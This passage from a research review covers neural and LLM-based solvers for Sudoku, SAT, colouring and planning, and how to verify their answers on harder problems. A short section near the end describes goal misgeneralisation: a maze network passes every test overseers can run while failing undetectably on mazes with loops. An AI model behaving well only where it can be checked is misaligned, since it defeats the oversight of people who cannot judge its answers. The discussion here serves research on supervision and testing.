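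| B | C | Link A–B | Link B–C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red | Grey | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey | Red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey | Grey | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The only correct colouring has the lowest total energy. If a fourth point is linked to C, the solver adds a third copy of the same energy. The network was trained only on pairs of linked points, but the sum can describe a graph of any size.

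In their tutorial *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) explain that adding energies works like a logical "and", because the total is lowest only where every part is low. Each part must also be accurate on the cases that arise in the larger problem, which is easier when the constraint is small. A clause with three variables has only eight possible assignments, seven of them valid, so training can cover them all.

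The search is harder, however, because the answers that satisfy every constraint may occupy a tiny region, far from the answers that any one constraint alone would lead to. Oarga and Du therefore search with up to 1,024 candidates at once, which they call particles. At every step, the solver copies low-energy candidates, drops high-energy ones, adds noise and moves each candidate towards lower energy.

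They tested this on the N-queens puzzle, which asks for N queens on an N×N chessboard with no two in the same row, column or diagonal. The network trained on the eight rows of a single solved 8×8 board, learning that a row should contain exactly one queen. The solver then applied the same energy to every row, column and diagonal. It produced 97 valid boards in 100 attempts, while the best competing network produced 41. With 8 particles instead of 1,024, the solver produced only 9. These boards were the same size as the training board, so they test whether copies of the learned energy combine correctly, not whether the method works on larger boards.

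After training on clauses from 3-SAT formulas with 10 to 20 variables, the composed solver solved 91 of 100 formulas with 20 variables and 43 of 100 larger formulas with 50. Another network, NSNet, solved 58 and 37. On the larger formulas, the composed solver left fewer than one of the 218 clauses unsatisfied on average, so many of its failed attempts were close to a solution.

Oarga and Du got those scores by training on single clauses and then fine-tuning the summed energy on complete formulas. Without the fine-tuning, the solver found solutions to only 57 of the 20-variable formulas. Focused Metropolis Search, the classical method described earlier, solved nearly all satisfiable 3-SAT formulas of this size and larger.

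Oarga and Du's solver did less well on graph colouring, where a conflict is a link whose two ends have the same colour. On random graphs with 81 to 99 points, it left 29 conflicts on average, or about one link in seven, while the best competing network left 54. A valid colouring has no conflicts, so neither result is close to one.

### False valleys and a convex remedy

A sum of energies can have valleys that don't correspond to any solution. *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models*, by Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues (2026), gives an example with a single number y and two energies:

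E(y) = (y² − 1)² + α(y − 1)²

The left-hand term is lowest at both y = 1 and y = −1, and the right-hand term is lowest only at y = 1, so the total energy is lowest at y = 1, where it is zero. But if α is 0.1, there is another valley, called a spurious minimum, near y = −0.95, where the energy is about 0.39. A search that starts nearby moves to the bottom of this valley and stops, because every small change from there raises the energy.

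Roketlishvili and colleagues avoid such valleys by making every energy convex, or bowl-shaped. A convex function lies on or below the straight line between any two points on its graph, so it can't have a separate, higher valley. The sum of any number of convex functions is also convex. To keep each energy convex, they restrict certain weights in the network that computes it to positive values. They also limit the search to certain fractional answers. In N-queens, for example, the numbers in every row and column must add up to one.

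Convexity creates a different problem. Suppose two linked points must have different colours, one red and one grey. Red–grey and grey–red are both correct, so both should have the lowest energy. A convex energy must then be just as low halfway between them, where each point is half red and half grey, so the search can minimise the energy without finding a usable colouring.

The solver has to round such fractional answers, and the result may break a rule. Roketlishvili and colleagues therefore add a tiny random preference to break ties, run the search from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest energy. They trained on one 8×8 board and measured how often this method produced valid boards of other sizes.

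| Board | 1 start | 8 starts | 64 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 14% | 80% | 100% |
| 8×8 | 13% | 51% | 100% |
| 9×9 | 6% | 48% | 100% |
| 10×10 | 4% | 20% | 82% |

The method works on larger boards, but it depends heavily on restarts, even though there are no false valleys to escape. It still needs only about 3,300 energy evaluations per 8×8 board, compared with 206,000 for the particle search. The improvement in accuracy is less certain, because Oarga and Du's published code solved 75 of 100 boards when Roketlishvili and colleagues ran it, instead of the reported 97.

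On random graphs with 81 to 99 points, the convex energies reduced the average number of conflicts from 29 to about 5, but only 4 of 100 colourings were fully correct. No colourings were fully correct on two other kinds of graph of similar size. The convex solver also solved only about 70% of 20-variable 3-SAT formulas, fewer than Oarga and Du reported, and the study did not test larger formulas.

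No version of this remedy is likely to work for every problem. Roketlishvili and colleagues prove that if someone could efficiently build convex energies whose lowest points always rounded to a solution, computers could efficiently solve problems such as 3-SAT and graph colouring. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm for these problems exists.

### Training on one's own solutions

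A solver that is slightly better than its training data can produce the data for its next round of training. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used this idea with a small, ordinary transformer:

1. Train the model on easy problems with correct solutions.
2. Generate problems that are one step harder, such as additions with one more digit.
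3. Let the model solve them, and filter out answers that are probably wrong.
4. Train on all the data collected so far, drawing half of the examples from the newest set.
5. Return to step 2.

People supply correct solutions only for the easy problems. But the model also trains on harder ones, so the final result doesn't show that it can generalise from easy problems alone. In each round, the model only has to generalise to problems one step harder.

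| Task | Correct solutions supplied up to | Length reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying a string | 10 symbols | 120 symbols | None |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | about 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5×5 digits | 9×9 digits | Length and vote |
| Paths through a maze | 9 moves | about 30 moves | Vote |

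The maze result is weaker evidence than it looks. The mazes had no loops and always contained 30 points, so a path of nearly 30 moves passes through almost all of them and leaves few wrong turns to take.

The filters do not use the correct answers. Lee and colleagues noticed that wrong answers to unfamiliar, longer problems were often too short, because the model had left out digits or whole steps. The length filter removes answers that are much shorter than the longest one in the same batch.

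The majority vote in multiplication used five models trained from different random starting weights and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On five-digit by six-digit problems, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct.

The model solved 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit multiplications after seven rounds without a filter, but nearly all of them with both filters.

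Filtering matters because wrong answers feed back into training. A model that trains on mistakes in 11-digit additions makes more mistakes with 12 digits, and those mistakes become training data for the next round. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Without a filter, accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed after a few rounds.

Mistakes do not always compound. When Lee and colleagues inserted errors on purpose, the model tolerated them up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Completely random answers did less damage than realistic mistakes, such as a missing digit near the end, probably because a model can learn to drop a digit consistently but random answers contain no pattern to learn. The model became less accurate over time on the examples it had got wrong, so further training reinforced those mistakes.

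Later rounds can take larger steps, because the model generalises further as it trains on longer problems. A faster schedule reached 10×10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. But Lee and colleagues chose its steps by checking accuracy against known answers, which wouldn't be available for problems no one can yet solve.

The loop also can't start if the model fails completely at the next level of difficulty. Multiplication without written steps did not generalise at all, so there were too few correct answers to learn from.

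### Writing a program instead of an answer

In Oarga and Du's colouring tests, DeepSeek-R1 left an average of 4 conflicts on small random graphs and 78 on large ones when it wrote out its answers directly. A model can instead write a program that solves the problem, so that it doesn't have to carry out every step itself.

A correct program, such as breadth-first search for mazes, works on problems of any size because its instructions don't depend on the size. The computer also follows the instructions exactly, so errors don't build up as they do when a language model writes out each step. People can read the program, test it and sometimes prove that it is correct.

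In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs that choose a valuable set of items when some pairs gain or lose value together, some items require others and some can't be combined. Better selections earned a higher reward, but those that broke a rule earned nothing for their value.

They then applied one program from each of three training runs, unchanged, to 1,000 test instances. The table compares these programs with other methods. The gap is the average shortfall from the best selection that any method found, counting only valid selections.

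| Method | Valid selections | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, best of 64 programs for each instance | 85.6% | 28.7% |
| Trained model, new program for each instance | 97.8% | 4.8% |
| Trained model, one program reused | 97.9% | 4.3% |
| Hand-written simulated annealing | 95.6% | 5.3% |
| CP-SAT, a conventional solver | 98.3% | 1.0% |

Writing a new program for each instance didn't help, so the trained model had produced a general method. On the hardest instances, where a simple greedy method loses at least 10% of the value, the median gap of the trained model's programs stayed below 5%. But the test instances came from the same benchmark as the training ones, so these results don't show how the programs would do on much larger problems.

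Nearly all of the trained model's valid programs used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse selection in order to escape a dead end. The original model often tried to write the same algorithm but got a detail wrong. Correct annealing accepts a worse selection with probability

exp((new value − current value) / T)

where the temperature T falls over time. In 29% of the original model's annealing programs, the formula used the best value found so far instead of the current one. Suppose the best value is 100, the current value is 80 and T is 5. A change that lowers the value to 79 should be accepted 82% of the time, but the faulty program accepts it 1.5% of the time. It even rejects 98% of changes that would raise the value to 81. Such a program runs without an error message and can return valid selections, so only their poor quality reveals the mistake.

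### Evolving a whole solver

Another approach keeps the language model's weights fixed and improves the program over many attempts. *A2DEPT* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with several programs and has a language model make small edits, rewrite the main procedure or combine two programs. The system adds any missing functions, runs each program on a set of instances and uses the scores to choose which programs to develop further. It sometimes continues from a worse program, because a large change may not improve the scores until later.

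Earlier systems evolved one part of a program, such as the rule for choosing the next customer, and left the rest fixed. The table shows how far each method's solutions were from the best known ones. A2DEPT and the earlier systems used the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2. Gurobi is a commercial solver.

| Problem | A2DEPT | Best earlier system | Specialised network | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
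| Placing facilities | 11.5% | 14.1% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Delivery routes | 8.8% | 17.4% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | 19.0% | 26.6% | 16.6% | 7.2% |
| Largest set of unlinked points | 4.2% | 11.4% | 14.3% | 4.3% |

Evolving the whole program worked better than evolving one part, but the specialised networks still did better on three of the four problems. On problems with tighter rules, A2DEPT's programs found no valid solution for 2.6% of electric-vehicle routing instances and 15.9% of project-scheduling instances, although the earlier systems failed more often on both.

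### What can go wrong with a program

A program can be correct at every size but take too long to be useful on large instances. Trying every way to colour 20 points with three colours means checking about 3.5 billion colourings, which takes a few seconds at a billion per second. With 40 points, it would take nearly 400 years. Programs from Massoudi and colleagues' trained model failed only by exceeding the five-second limit, which happened on 2.2% of instances.

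Many solver programs are heuristics, which aim for good answers without guaranteeing the best one. They often contain numbers that suit the instances used to develop them. Suppose an annealing program starts at a temperature of 1,000 and lowers it by 1% after each attempted change. The temperature falls below 1 after 688 attempts, which is about 34 per item for an instance with 20 items, but only about one for every three items for an instance with 2,000. The program might still return a valid selection for the larger instance, but it would have explored very little. Developers who want a heuristic to work on larger instances therefore need to test it on them or make such numbers depend on the instance's size.

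A heuristic can also depend on the program around it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that rules evolved in one procedure for building delivery-style tours could fail when used in another. In job scheduling, when experts supplied the moves for improving a schedule, the earlier systems reduced their gap to 10.8%, compared with A2DEPT's 19.0%. Replacing the language model's guidance with random guidance made the results only modestly worse, so most of that advantage came from the experts.

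Longer programs are also more likely to break. In A2DEPT's early tests, a larger share of programs failed to run when the language model had to write more of the solver. Some later failures came from edits that changed how one function stored its data while other functions were still written for the old format.

### What the designer has to know

The methods differ most in the knowledge that people must supply.

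| Method | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| One energy for the whole puzzle | Solved examples and a way to corrupt them |
| Composed energies | Examples of one constraint, and a list of the constraints in every new instance |
| Self-training | Solved easy problems, a way to generate slightly harder ones and a filter |
| Written programs | A description of the problem, sample instances and a program that scores answers |

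Composed energies work on larger problems partly because the designer has identified the rules. For N-queens, colouring and 3-SAT, anyone who can list the constraints can also give them to a conventional solver. The method is more useful when people know how the parts of a problem fit together but can't write down what makes each part valid. In crosswords, for example, Oarga and Du trained a network to match clues with five-letter words and combined its energies across the rows and columns. This method got 80% of the letters and 51% of the words right.

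Self-training requires the designer to know less about a problem's rules but more about what makes it difficult. An extra digit makes an addition problem slightly harder, but there is no equally simple way to produce a slightly harder theorem. The designer also has to choose a format that lets the solver learn the next level of difficulty, such as writing out the stages of a multiplication.

If a language model writes the solver as a program, it supplies much of the algorithmic knowledge, but the designer still has to define success precisely, which can be hard even when the rules are easy to check. When Massoudi and colleagues changed only how they estimated the scale of the values used in the reward, the share of valid selections fell from 97.8% to 70.4%, and the results varied widely between training runs.

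## When can an answer to a harder problem be trusted?

We can trust an answer that a reliable program has verified, however hard the problem is and however poorly the solver generalises. Without such a check, we must rely on signals from the solver or on its record with similar problems. Both are weaker evidence when the problem is unlike those used in training and testing.

### What a program can check

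Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, but a quick check doesn't always settle everything we want to know.

| Answer | What a program can check quickly | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A filled Sudoku grid | Every rule and every given digit | Nothing |
| Values that satisfy a logic formula | Every clause | Nothing |
| A formal proof | Every step | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
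| A delivery tour | Its length, and whether it visits every stop | Whether a shorter tour exists |
| "This formula has no solution" | A proof, if the solver supplies a short enough one | Everything, if it doesn't |
| A plan for a robot | Whether each action is possible and the plan reaches the goal | Whether the plan is wise |

The record of OpenAI's models on easier problems could not have shown that their proof of the local smoothing conjecture was right, but the proof could be checked in Lean, a program that applies the same fixed rules to every step of every proof. The novelty of the problem therefore doesn't make the check less reliable. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture, but they don't have to trust the models.

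A check also has to cover every condition that a correct answer must meet. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) describes a network's answer to a Sudoku puzzle. The answer had no repeated digits in any row, column or box, but it was wrong because the network had changed one of the given digits. A program that looked only for repeated digits would have accepted it.

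### The certification debate

*Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues that networks should work together with conventional symbolic programs when three conditions hold: people can write down the rules, checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one, and mistakes have serious consequences. In the proposed design, a network suggests an answer and a program checks it. If the answer breaks a rule, the program reports where, and the network tries again. After a set number of failures, a conventional solver takes over. Every answer must pass a check before the system returns it, so even a very poor network can't cause an invalid result.

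Kong and colleagues draw their main evidence from the Sudoku test described earlier for IRED, in which most test grids have fewer given digits than the training grids. The best network they cite, AKOrN, is weight-tied and has units that behave like coupled oscillators. It still failed on 10.5% of the harder puzzles after 4,096 runs on each. They argue that more computation cannot eliminate such failures. They say they would be proved wrong by a network that breaks the rules on less than 1% of a shifted benchmark chosen in advance, without using a checker or having the rules built into its design.

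Other researchers have since nearly matched this result on the same harder puzzles. *C-voting* (Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues, 2026) kept AKOrN unchanged but selected the run with the highest confidence instead of the lowest energy. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) used a network in which each cell repeatedly updates itself from its immediate neighbours.

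| Network | Runs per puzzle | Choice of answer | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKOrN | 1 | None | 51.7% |
| AKOrN | 4,096 | Lowest energy | 89.5% |
| AKOrN | 4,096 | Highest confidence | 94.4% |
| Cellular automaton | 1 | None | 66.1% |
| Cellular automaton | 2,048 | Highest confidence | 98.5% |

A different selection rule nearly halved AKOrN's 10.5% failure rate with the same number of runs, so that rate was not a limit on AKOrN or on neural solvers in general. The theorem Kong and colleagues cite, that any neural network must be wrong on some inputs, doesn't show how common those inputs are. The cellular automaton's 1.5% failure rate is still above Kong and colleagues' 1% target. The networks that solve over 99% of Sudoku-Extreme don't meet the target either, because they trained on puzzles from the same collection.

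A cellular automaton with only 10,000 weights did better than the target on mazes. After training on 9×9 mazes, it solved 100% of the 201×201 test mazes. This is impressive generalisation to larger problems, but mazes without loops, unlike Sudoku, can be solved by a simple local method.

Kong and colleagues' strongest point is that a success rate doesn't show which answers are wrong, whatever the exact failure rate. A 98.5% success rate on 18,000 test puzzles leaves about 270 wrong answers. A program can find them all by checking every grid, and since each check takes less than a microsecond, there is little reason to skip it.

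The argument for keeping the network is weaker, at least for ordinary Sudoku. Kong and colleagues report that a network takes about 10 milliseconds to propose an answer, while the conventional solver tdoku takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest puzzles. Running tdoku alone would be faster and fully reliable.

A network is more useful when the solver is slow or can't read the input. In NeurASP, a network reads digits from images and a conventional solver then solves the puzzle. NeurASP needed only 25 training examples because people supplied the rules, whereas a network that also had to learn the rules needed 216,000. If the network misreads a digit, the solver will correctly solve a different puzzle from the one in the image.

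Kong and colleagues report that checking also helps outside Sudoku, but some checks are stronger than others. For delivery tours with 100 stops and fixed time windows, one network broke the timing rules in 38.22% of tours. A newer system that repeatedly corrects its tours reduced this to 0.03%. The check covers timing but not tour length. In programming, the language model GPT-4 solved 80% of a set of problems, and 91% when it revised its programs using tests it had written. The remaining 9% show that a program can pass such tests and still be wrong, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs.

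### Signals from the solver

When no program can check an answer, the solver's own behaviour may offer some evidence of whether it is right. This evidence can help to choose the best of several answers to the same problem, which requires only that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. It can also help to decide whether to accept an answer at all, which requires a given score to mean the same thing on new problems as on old ones.

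Confidence can work well for choosing among answers. For Sudoku, Kubo and colleagues calculate it by averaging the probability of the network's most probable digit across all blank cells. If a grid has two blank cells with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the confidence is 0.8. The table above shows that ranking answers by confidence remained useful on puzzles with fewer givens than those in training.

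Confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct answer on a set of 30×30 mazes. Kubo and colleagues ran their own weight-tied network from 32 starting states on each of 32 mazes. Its confidence was high even when the answer was wrong, and barely depended on the starting state. In Sudoku, wrong answers usually had lower and more variable confidence. Some of the confident maze answers marked wrong may have been correct routes, because the data list only one shortest path per maze.

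If every run makes the same mistake, a majority vote will confirm it. Agreement between runs is more informative when their mistakes differ, as they did when Lee and colleagues used five separately trained models to filter answers to multiplications slightly longer than those in training. The filter worked one step beyond the training range, but that doesn't show that it would work many steps beyond.

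Convergence, meaning the network's state has almost stopped changing, is a reliable sign of a correct answer only for some networks. The incorrect Sudoku answer with the altered given came from a network whose last update changed its state by about two parts in ten million. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* also shows a network that had the right answer to a different puzzle while it kept cycling through three states.

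*Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how well convergence separates right answers from wrong ones on Sudoku-Extreme. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has converged more fully than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.50, no better than chance, with a conventional training method, and 1.00, perfect to two decimal places, with the paper's own method. Huang and colleagues' rule for choosing between runs also depended on how the network was trained, and they warn against treating convergence as a general guarantee of correctness. Both studies used test puzzles from the same collection as the training puzzles, so neither shows whether convergence remains a reliable signal on harder ones.

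Halting time, the number of iterations before a network stops, is more closely related to difficulty than to correctness. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.73 between halting time and the number of steps a backtracking program needed. For two other networks tested on 42,023 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) found rank correlations of only 0.37 and 0.20 between halting time and the number of backtracks. Even a strong correlation with difficulty would not make a quick answer reliable. The model that learned the 15 puzzle, for example, was almost certain of its wrong first moves on very easy boards.

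### Acceptance thresholds on harder tasks

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) directly tests whether such signals still work when the task changes. It covers seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters and several signals, including the probabilities a model assigned to the words it wrote and a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state. For each signal, Balaji used arithmetic word problems from GSM8K to set a threshold above which to accept an answer. The threshold was meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers no higher than the model's overall error rate on GSM8K, which is a lenient target.

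Balaji then applied the same thresholds to science questions, general-knowledge questions and logic puzzles, giving 72 combinations of model, signal and new task. In 45 of them, the model's overall error rate on the new task was above the target, and in 40 of those 45 the error rate among accepted answers was above it too. In the other 27, where the new task was easier, the error rate among accepted answers never exceeded the target.

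The signals had lost most of their value. In the median case, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the error rate among all answers. If a model got 40% of the new questions wrong, about 38% of its accepted answers would still be wrong. These tasks differed from GSM8K in subject as well as difficulty, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. But an operator who moved a threshold to a harder task would face the same problem, and couldn't detect it from the threshold alone.

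Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers can also make a signal less reliable, because it favours wrong answers that happen to score well. Balaji used the classifier to pick the best of up to 32 answers. For one model, the accuracy of the chosen answer peaked with two candidates and was 3.3 percentage points lower with 32. For another, accuracy kept rising, by 7.7 points in total. These estimates are uncertain.

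### Can a network learn to check?

Another option is to train a network as the verifier. This would be most useful where people can recognise good solutions but can't write down the rules. The verifier would have to generalise to harder problems too.

Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, studied when a transformer trained on short plans can check longer ones. The transformer receives a starting situation, a list of actions and a goal, and must decide whether every action is possible and the plan reaches the goal. The researchers extended C-RASP, the counting language described earlier, to cover plans with more objects than any in training. As before, the guarantees apply to an idealised learner.

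The result depends on how the actions work. Suppose a plan adds coloured balls to a bag, and removing a colour takes out all the balls of that colour. If the rules forbid adding a colour that is already there or removing one that isn't, the verifier can find out whether the bag contains red by counting:

red at the start (1 or 0) + times added − times removed

A result of 1 means yes and 0 means no. Transformers can learn to count this way on plans of any length. But if the rules allow redundant actions, the plan "add red, add red, remove red" gives 1 even though the bag has no red balls. The verifier then has to find the last action that affected red, which is the same task as finding the last symbol other than e. Transformers failed to generalise on that task in the earlier experiments.

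Actions whose effects depend on the current state can be harder still. In the game Lights Out, pressing a light flips it and its neighbours between on and off. Whether a light ends up on depends on whether it was flipped an odd or even number of times, which is the parity task that C-RASP cannot express.

Experiments with small transformers matched these predictions. Sarrof and colleagues trained them on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. As plans got longer, the transformers stayed accurate on the strict version of the bag problem but became less accurate on the version with redundant actions. They did no better than chance on ordinary Lights Out.

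The transformers generalised perfectly to the longer plans when Lights Out was rewritten so that each action also specifies which of the affected lights are currently on. Pressing a corner light, for example, becomes eight actions (2³, for the light and its two neighbours). The way people describe a problem can therefore determine whether a learned verifier generalises. Many standard planning problems already have the favourable form, including 70% of those in one track of a 2023 planning competition.

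These results apply to transformers that answer without written reasoning and that check plans rather than make them. A conventional program could check every plan in these experiments by simulating each action, so learned verification would matter only where no one can write such a program.

A learned verifier can also make safer mistakes. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes such a verifier for puzzles similar to river crossings. It accepts only moves that the problem statement lists or that it has already learned are valid. When it wrongly rejects a valid move, it adds that move to those it accepts. On an unfamiliar puzzle it may reject a correct solution, but it won't accept an invalid one as long as its feedback about which moves are valid is accurate.

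### Supervision beyond human judgement

An answer is hardest to trust when no program can check it and people can judge only answers to easier problems. They can train a model to behave as intended on the easy problems, but they have to assume that it will do the same on the hard ones. If it doesn't, they can't observe the failure directly, because they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Testing could lead people to trust a maze solver too much. Suppose they could recognise shortest paths only in mazes without loops. DT-Net would pass every standard test they could give it, at any size, so more tests of the same kind would only increase their confidence. They could not notice that it leaves loops in its answers to mazes with loops, which Knutson and colleagues regard as goal misgeneralisation.

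A second model trained to judge the first also learns from easy cases, so trusting it still assumes that what it learned applies to harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues trained a reward model on easier mathematics, and it helped choose solutions to harder problems. But we know this only because they had correct answers to those problems.

Such experiments let researchers rehearse for problems whose answers no one can judge. They train on easier levels, treat a harder level as if no one could judge it, and then check the results against the hidden answers. Success shows that a method can generalise from those easier levels to that harder one. It makes success at the next level more plausible, but people cannot confirm it until they find some way to judge answers at that level.

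Even a few reliable judgements on hard cases are therefore valuable. Balaji's calculation gives a minimum number for a statistical guarantee. If the true error rate among accepted answers were α, the chance that n of them would all be right is (1 − α)ⁿ. To be 90% confident that the error rate is below α, this chance must be no more than 10%:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.1

Showing with 90% confidence that a model's error rate is below 10% takes at least 22 correct answers in a row. For 1%, it takes 230. A single mistake raises the number of answers needed in either case. The test problems have to be the kind people intend to use the model on, so thousands of easy cases can't replace them. Even when experts can't judge a whole answer, they may be able to judge parts of it, such as a calculation or a prediction that later events will test.

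### How to test a solver on harder problems

The results so far suggest a procedure for testing whether a solver generalises to harder problems:

1. **Record the training range on every relevant axis.** For Sudoku, these include the size of the grid, the number of givens and the number of backtracks. Structural features matter too, such as whether mazes contain loops or start in a dead end.
2. **Change one axis at a time, then several together.** Sarrof and colleagues kept plans at 100 actions while adding objects, then kept the number of objects fixed while making plans longer. Without this separation, they could not have told which change caused a failure.
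3. **Include easier problems.** HRM failed on nearly complete Sudoku grids, a weakness that no test on hard puzzles would have exposed.
4. **Report accuracy separately for each level of difficulty.** Give the number of problems at each level, and report both fully correct solutions and correct parts.
5. **Keep the hardest level for a single final test.** Researchers should not use it to choose the network, the number of iterations, the number of restarts or the stopping point in training.
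6. **Count checked and unchecked answers separately.** Kong and colleagues suggest recording whether a program verified each answer, a conventional solver supplied it or no one checked it. The computation spent on each answer also belongs in the report.
7. **State the range tested.** A claim that a solver "generalises to larger mazes" should say how much larger, and which other features stayed the same.

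The Sudoku benchmark in the certification debate shows why the fourth step matters. Its test puzzles have 47 to 64 blank cells, with 1,000 puzzles at each of the 18 levels. The training puzzles have 39 to 50 blanks, so four of the test levels are within the training range. The cellular automaton solves 98.5% of the test puzzles overall. It may solve about 98.5% at every level, but if all of its roughly 270 failures were at the hardest level, it would solve only 73% of the puzzles there.

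A solver that gets all 1,000 test problems right could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to problems drawn in the same way as the test problems. Trusting the solver on mazes twice as large, or on mazes with a feature that the test left out, requires a new test or a check of each answer.
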